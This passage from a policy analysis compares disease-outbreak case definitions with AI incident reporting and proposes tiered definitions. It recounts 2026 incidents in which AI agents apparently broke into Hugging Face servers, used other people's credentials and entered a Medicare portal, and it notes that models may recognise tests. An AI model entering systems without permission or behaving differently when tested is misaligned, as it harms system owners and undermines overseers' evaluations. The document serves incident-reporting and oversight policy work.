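Health and veterinary authorities have practical rules for acting on suspected disease before it is confirmed, but these rules suit AI only where the two problems are alike. Disease and AI are most alike in what people must do after the first sign, and they differ most in how people find out whether the sign was real.

### Where the comparison holds

In both fields, the first steps cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. A ban on moving cattle can end the next day, and a developer that pauses an evaluation mainly loses time. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping its hacking evaluations about five and a half hours after the first alert, before it had any reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

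Harm can also grow while people check. OpenAI's agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. Within 12 hours they were running commands on the company's servers, and within two days they were copying its private code. An AI incident may therefore leave even less time for confirmation than foot-and-mouth disease did in Britain in February 2001, when the number of infected farms took about three days to double.

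Waiting to confirm a dangerous capability can be safer than waiting to confirm an outbreak, because a virus can spread without anyone intending it to, whereas a capability does harm only when a person or an agent uses it. If the developer has cut off access to the model, another month of testing does little harm beyond the delay. If millions of people are using the model, the case for acting on the first sign is much closer to the case for closing a farm where disease is suspected.

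Candour hurts AI developers, as it does cattle exporters. Legal protection may encourage candour in other fields too. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from disclosure in lawsuits.

### Where it breaks down

A laboratory can confirm foot-and-mouth disease by testing for the virus's known genetic sequence, and any other competent laboratory would get the same result. AI has no agreed reference test, and even the terms for the dangers are unsettled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews how people in AI, defence, aviation and nuclear power define a loss of control, and concludes that none of these definitions gives policymakers enough to act on. It instead proposes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

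It is also unclear what counts as one case in AI, whereas vets can count infected animals or farms. The Hugging Face attack could be one case, two or many, because two different models took part in the intrusion and outside reviewers examined about 1,200 agents from that week. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or several.

When a farmer reports a sick cow, an official vet and a laboratory with no stake in the farm determine what is wrong. An AI developer often fills all three roles itself. OpenAI, for example, ran the agents, judged the alerts, held most of the evidence and chose the period that outside reviewers examined.

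A developer can also destroy evidence more thoroughly than a farmer. Antibodies in the rest of a herd may reveal an infection months after the farmer has buried the first carcass. A deleted log leaves no comparable trace unless the victim kept its own records. Wei and Heim note that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep less documentation.

Test results are also harder to interpret for AI than for disease. A blood sample contains the same virus as the animal it came from, but a model's behaviour depends on its setting. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT.

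Suppose a model breaks out in one run in 10 in a bare research setting and one run in 1,000 in the ChatGPT setting. A tester who made 100 runs in the ChatGPT setting would have about a 90% chance of seeing no break-outs, although a million similar runs would include about 1,000. A negative result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about other settings. If the model can recognise a test, the result may not be reliable even for the setting the tester meant to study.

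An outbreak report rarely helps anyone spread the disease, but a report on an AI incident may describe a working attack or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Wei and Heim observe that sharing information about security flaws carries risks, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. Many AI incidents involve both flaws and hazards. OpenAI privately told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, seven weeks before publishing its technical report. A regulator could similarly circulate a description of what happened and restrict access to the details of how it was done.

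### Where AI is easier

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a regulator usually knows which company to contact. Abraham and colleagues illustrate this advantage by comparing self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After one of Uber's test cars killed someone in 2018, the company immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. By contrast, people had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority could act, and nobody could recall the copies. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the risk from deepfakes jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data.

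A model whose weights are public is in the same position as those tools. A warning about it can help people defend themselves, but the developer can't withdraw the model.

Once developers know what to look for, they can also search their old records for earlier cases. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of past agent runs. Health authorities can do this kind of search only if someone kept the samples.

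Shutting off a model is much less destructive than culling herds, but it can take longer than expected. OpenAI connected its models with Hugging Face on 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work with the main family of models had stopped and the weights were locked. They later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

### An illustrative case definition

The next two tables illustrate what a case definition for AI might look like. No developer or regulator uses them. They cover one dangerous capability (carrying out a cyberattack without human help) and one kind of misbehaviour (entering an outside system without permission).

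| Tier | Unaided cyberattack (capability) | Unauthorised access to an outside system (misbehaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Any one of: a test score above an alert level set in advance; a working attack on a previously unknown flaw; a break-in at a real system | Any one of: an agent gets past the limits on its network access; an outside organisation reports an intrusion with some link to the developer; a log suggests that an agent entered a system without permission |
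| Probable | Two different kinds of evidence, at least one of them a complete attack on a real or simulated network without human help | The developer's logs identify the outside system and show an agent entering it or using someone else's credentials there |
| Confirmed | Experts independent of the developer reproduce a complete attack on a well-defended network, or verify one from the records | The developer's records match those of the system's owner, who confirms that it had not permitted the access |

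The suspected tier requires only one criterion, like the American definition for foot-and-mouth disease, because the steps it triggers impose little burden. The probable tier for a capability requires two different kinds of evidence because leaked answers or a grading mistake could inflate several similar test scores at once.

| Tier | Steps for a capability | Steps for misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
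| Suspected | Preserve logs and restrict access; a senior manager from outside the testing team reviews the case within 24 hours | Preserve logs, pause the run and search other logs for similar activity; the same review within 24 hours |
| Probable | Treat the model as having crossed the threshold; tell a government technical institute within 72 hours | Warn the system's owner within 24 hours; send the regulator a short first notice within 72 hours |
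| Confirmed | Keep the safeguards, file a full report and tell the public what the model can do, without the method | Send the regulator fuller reports in stages; tell the public once the owner has fixed any flaw |

A misbehaviour case could be closed when the logs show that the agent stayed within its limits, or when the owner says it allowed the access. A capability case would be harder to close, because a model that fails a test may still have the capability. Suspicion of a capability might lapse once two teams, one of them from outside the developer, had tried hard to get the model to carry out an attack and failed. The suspicion would return if the developer gave the model new tools or trained it further.

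Some of the terms would themselves need to be defined. For example, the AI Security Institute's December test would confirm the capability in GPT-6 Astra only if a network with automated controls but no security staff counts as "well-defended".

### When the 2026 cases would have reached each tier

| Case | Suspected | Probable | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, misbehaviour | Late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission | 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account | 20 July, when the two companies' records matched |
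| Hugging Face, capability | By 6 July, when OpenAI told JFrog about a new flaw its agents had exploited | 20 July, when the agents' complete attack on a real company came to light | 26 August at the earliest, and only if advisers hired by OpenAI count as independent |
| Medicare, misbehaviour | By 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded the incident | By 12 August, if that record identified the portal | 22 September, at the technical briefing |
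| Medicare, capability | By 12 August | Not on the public evidence | Not on the public evidence |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to warn Services Australia by 13 August, 28 days before it did. If the agency had still taken 12 days to get from the first email to the briefing, confirmation would have come on 25 August. The capability case would have remained a suspected case, because breaking into one vulnerable website is much easier than attacking a well-defended network.

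In the Hugging Face case, the suspected tier would have mattered most, because it would have required staff to search other logs in late May. They could have found that on 26 May agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. That would have been a probable case almost eight weeks before 20 July, and OpenAI would have had to warn Hugging Face, which might then have looked for other exposed credentials. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack.

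The suspected capability would also have required a senior review by 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. A reviewer might still have let the evaluations resume, since staff had by then repaired the service the agents had compromised.

These results make the definition look better than it is, because anyone who writes criteria after an event can make them fit it. The definition could also produce far too many suspected cases. If one agent run in a million met a criterion, a billion runs would produce 1,000 suspected cases, each needing a senior manager's attention within a day. A developer would probably have to automate the first steps and group related alerts into a single case.

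### Three existing proposals

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out the plan mentioned earlier, which would give a developer 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in its safety argument. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help someone with technical skills but no hacking expertise to carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure, and then discover that someone is using the model to attack an electricity substation. The claim is evidently false, so the developer would have to report the event even if the attack did not cut off any power.

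The plan makes developers do much of the thinking in advance. Ortega compares it with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. On-call staff may not know whether an attack on a water plant meets that definition, but they can check it against a written list of claims. The plan also suits dangerous capabilities better than most reporting laws do, because a worrying test score can weaken a claim before anyone misuses the model.

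Ortega acknowledges several gaps. A developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report, so Ortega suggests that a government agency could review each safety argument and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would close that loophole but bring back some of the vagueness, because people will disagree about what counts as "unacceptable" and so about what weakens the claim. The plan doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, though a set of tiers could help settle that. It also leaves open how to treat models with public weights.

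The plan also covers only models already in public use, so it would have missed the Medicare agent and the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, which were both internal. Ortega notes that developers could write safety arguments for internal use too, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to do so.

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They favour staged reports for severe incidents and some way to report near misses, though they do not recommend a single design. In one hospital study they cite, about 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system that accepts only reports of serious harm would therefore miss most of the incidents it could learn from.

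Their examples of vague rules and rules with loopholes are especially relevant to case definitions. When American car makers had to hand over documents about safety defects, some denied that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach notices, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI rule could fail in the same way if it covered only misalignment, which is the test Google applied to Gemini's break-ins.

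Abraham and colleagues borrow most directly from public health, but they study trends rather than single events. They sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases, which range from no evidence that it occurs, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. They then test whether a public database, the AI Incident Database, can be used to identify the right phase for self-driving cars. That database relies mostly on news reports, while California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days.

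Over 85 months, the two sources gave the same phase only 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, expresses this as a single number:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The database of news reports had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, although California recorded at least one collision in every month. Those 46 months account for much of the disagreement, but even in the other 39, the two sources agreed only 13 times.

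Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better by reading the same reports with some knowledge of the industry. They identified important changes from news of Waymo's and Cruise's cars arriving in California and of Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they read the news themselves, apparently after analysing the official data, so it is unclear how well a panel without that data would do. Abraham and colleagues describe their framework as a way to structure expert judgement rather than replace it.

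The result is a good argument for compulsory reports, since news coverage is a poor substitute. It also suggests that regulators need to know how much people use AI. If break-ins by agents doubled in a year while the number of agent runs quadrupled, the risk per run would have halved, but a regulator that received only incident reports would conclude that the problem was getting worse. The study is less helpful to a developer with one ambiguous alert, because a phase describes a whole class of incidents.

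### What other industries do better

**Nuclear power and laboratory safety** offer a better trigger for reporting some kinds of misbehaviour. Their rules require a report when a barrier fails, whether or not anyone is hurt. Ortega recounts that in 2024 an American nuclear operator notified the regulator because a backup containment structure was out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories that work with genetically engineered organisms must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if one escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill.

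The equivalent for AI would be a duty to report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment. Staff can usually check whether an agent got out much sooner than they can establish what it did outside. The rule would not help with dangerous capabilities, however, because a model can be good at virology without ever leaving its test environment.

Nuclear liability law may also be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to copy, for AI, the rules that make a nuclear operator responsible for an accident, cap what it must pay and require it to carry insurance. If a developer had to compensate victims regardless of who was at fault, reporting its own mistakes early might add less to what it owed.

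Aviation offers a better model than disease reporting for handling the developer's conflicting roles. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate airlines, which Wei and Heim think makes companies more willing to cooperate. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes aviation as the most informative model for reporting AI incidents. It cites Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the EU's system by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also recommended an independent investigation agency in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024).

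Aviation's system of voluntary reporting by pilots and other staff may be harder to copy. NASA's programme has received more than two million reports since 1975, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar scheme. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join one, because they compete fiercely and share little about their models. AI companies also have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

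**Cybersecurity** is the closest precedent for warning the owner of a system that an agent has entered, since the owner needs the same information whether the intruder was a person or an AI. It is less useful for repairing the AI, since further training may reduce misbehaviour without eliminating it. American cybersecurity reporting is also badly fragmented, with at least 45 requirements, some overlapping, from 22 federal agencies. A developer whose agent broke into a bank's computers could lose time working out which requirements applied.

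Gomez and colleagues drew on several fields to write eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They followed disease reporting in listing a few events that count even if no one has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. They also took a rule from financial regulation for assessing small incidents together when they share a cause.

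They tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lesser alert, and three did not qualify for any international response. One of those three was an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin, although help with such weapons is on the list. A possible reason is that the first criterion is whether AI was a cause, which may be unknown in the first few days.
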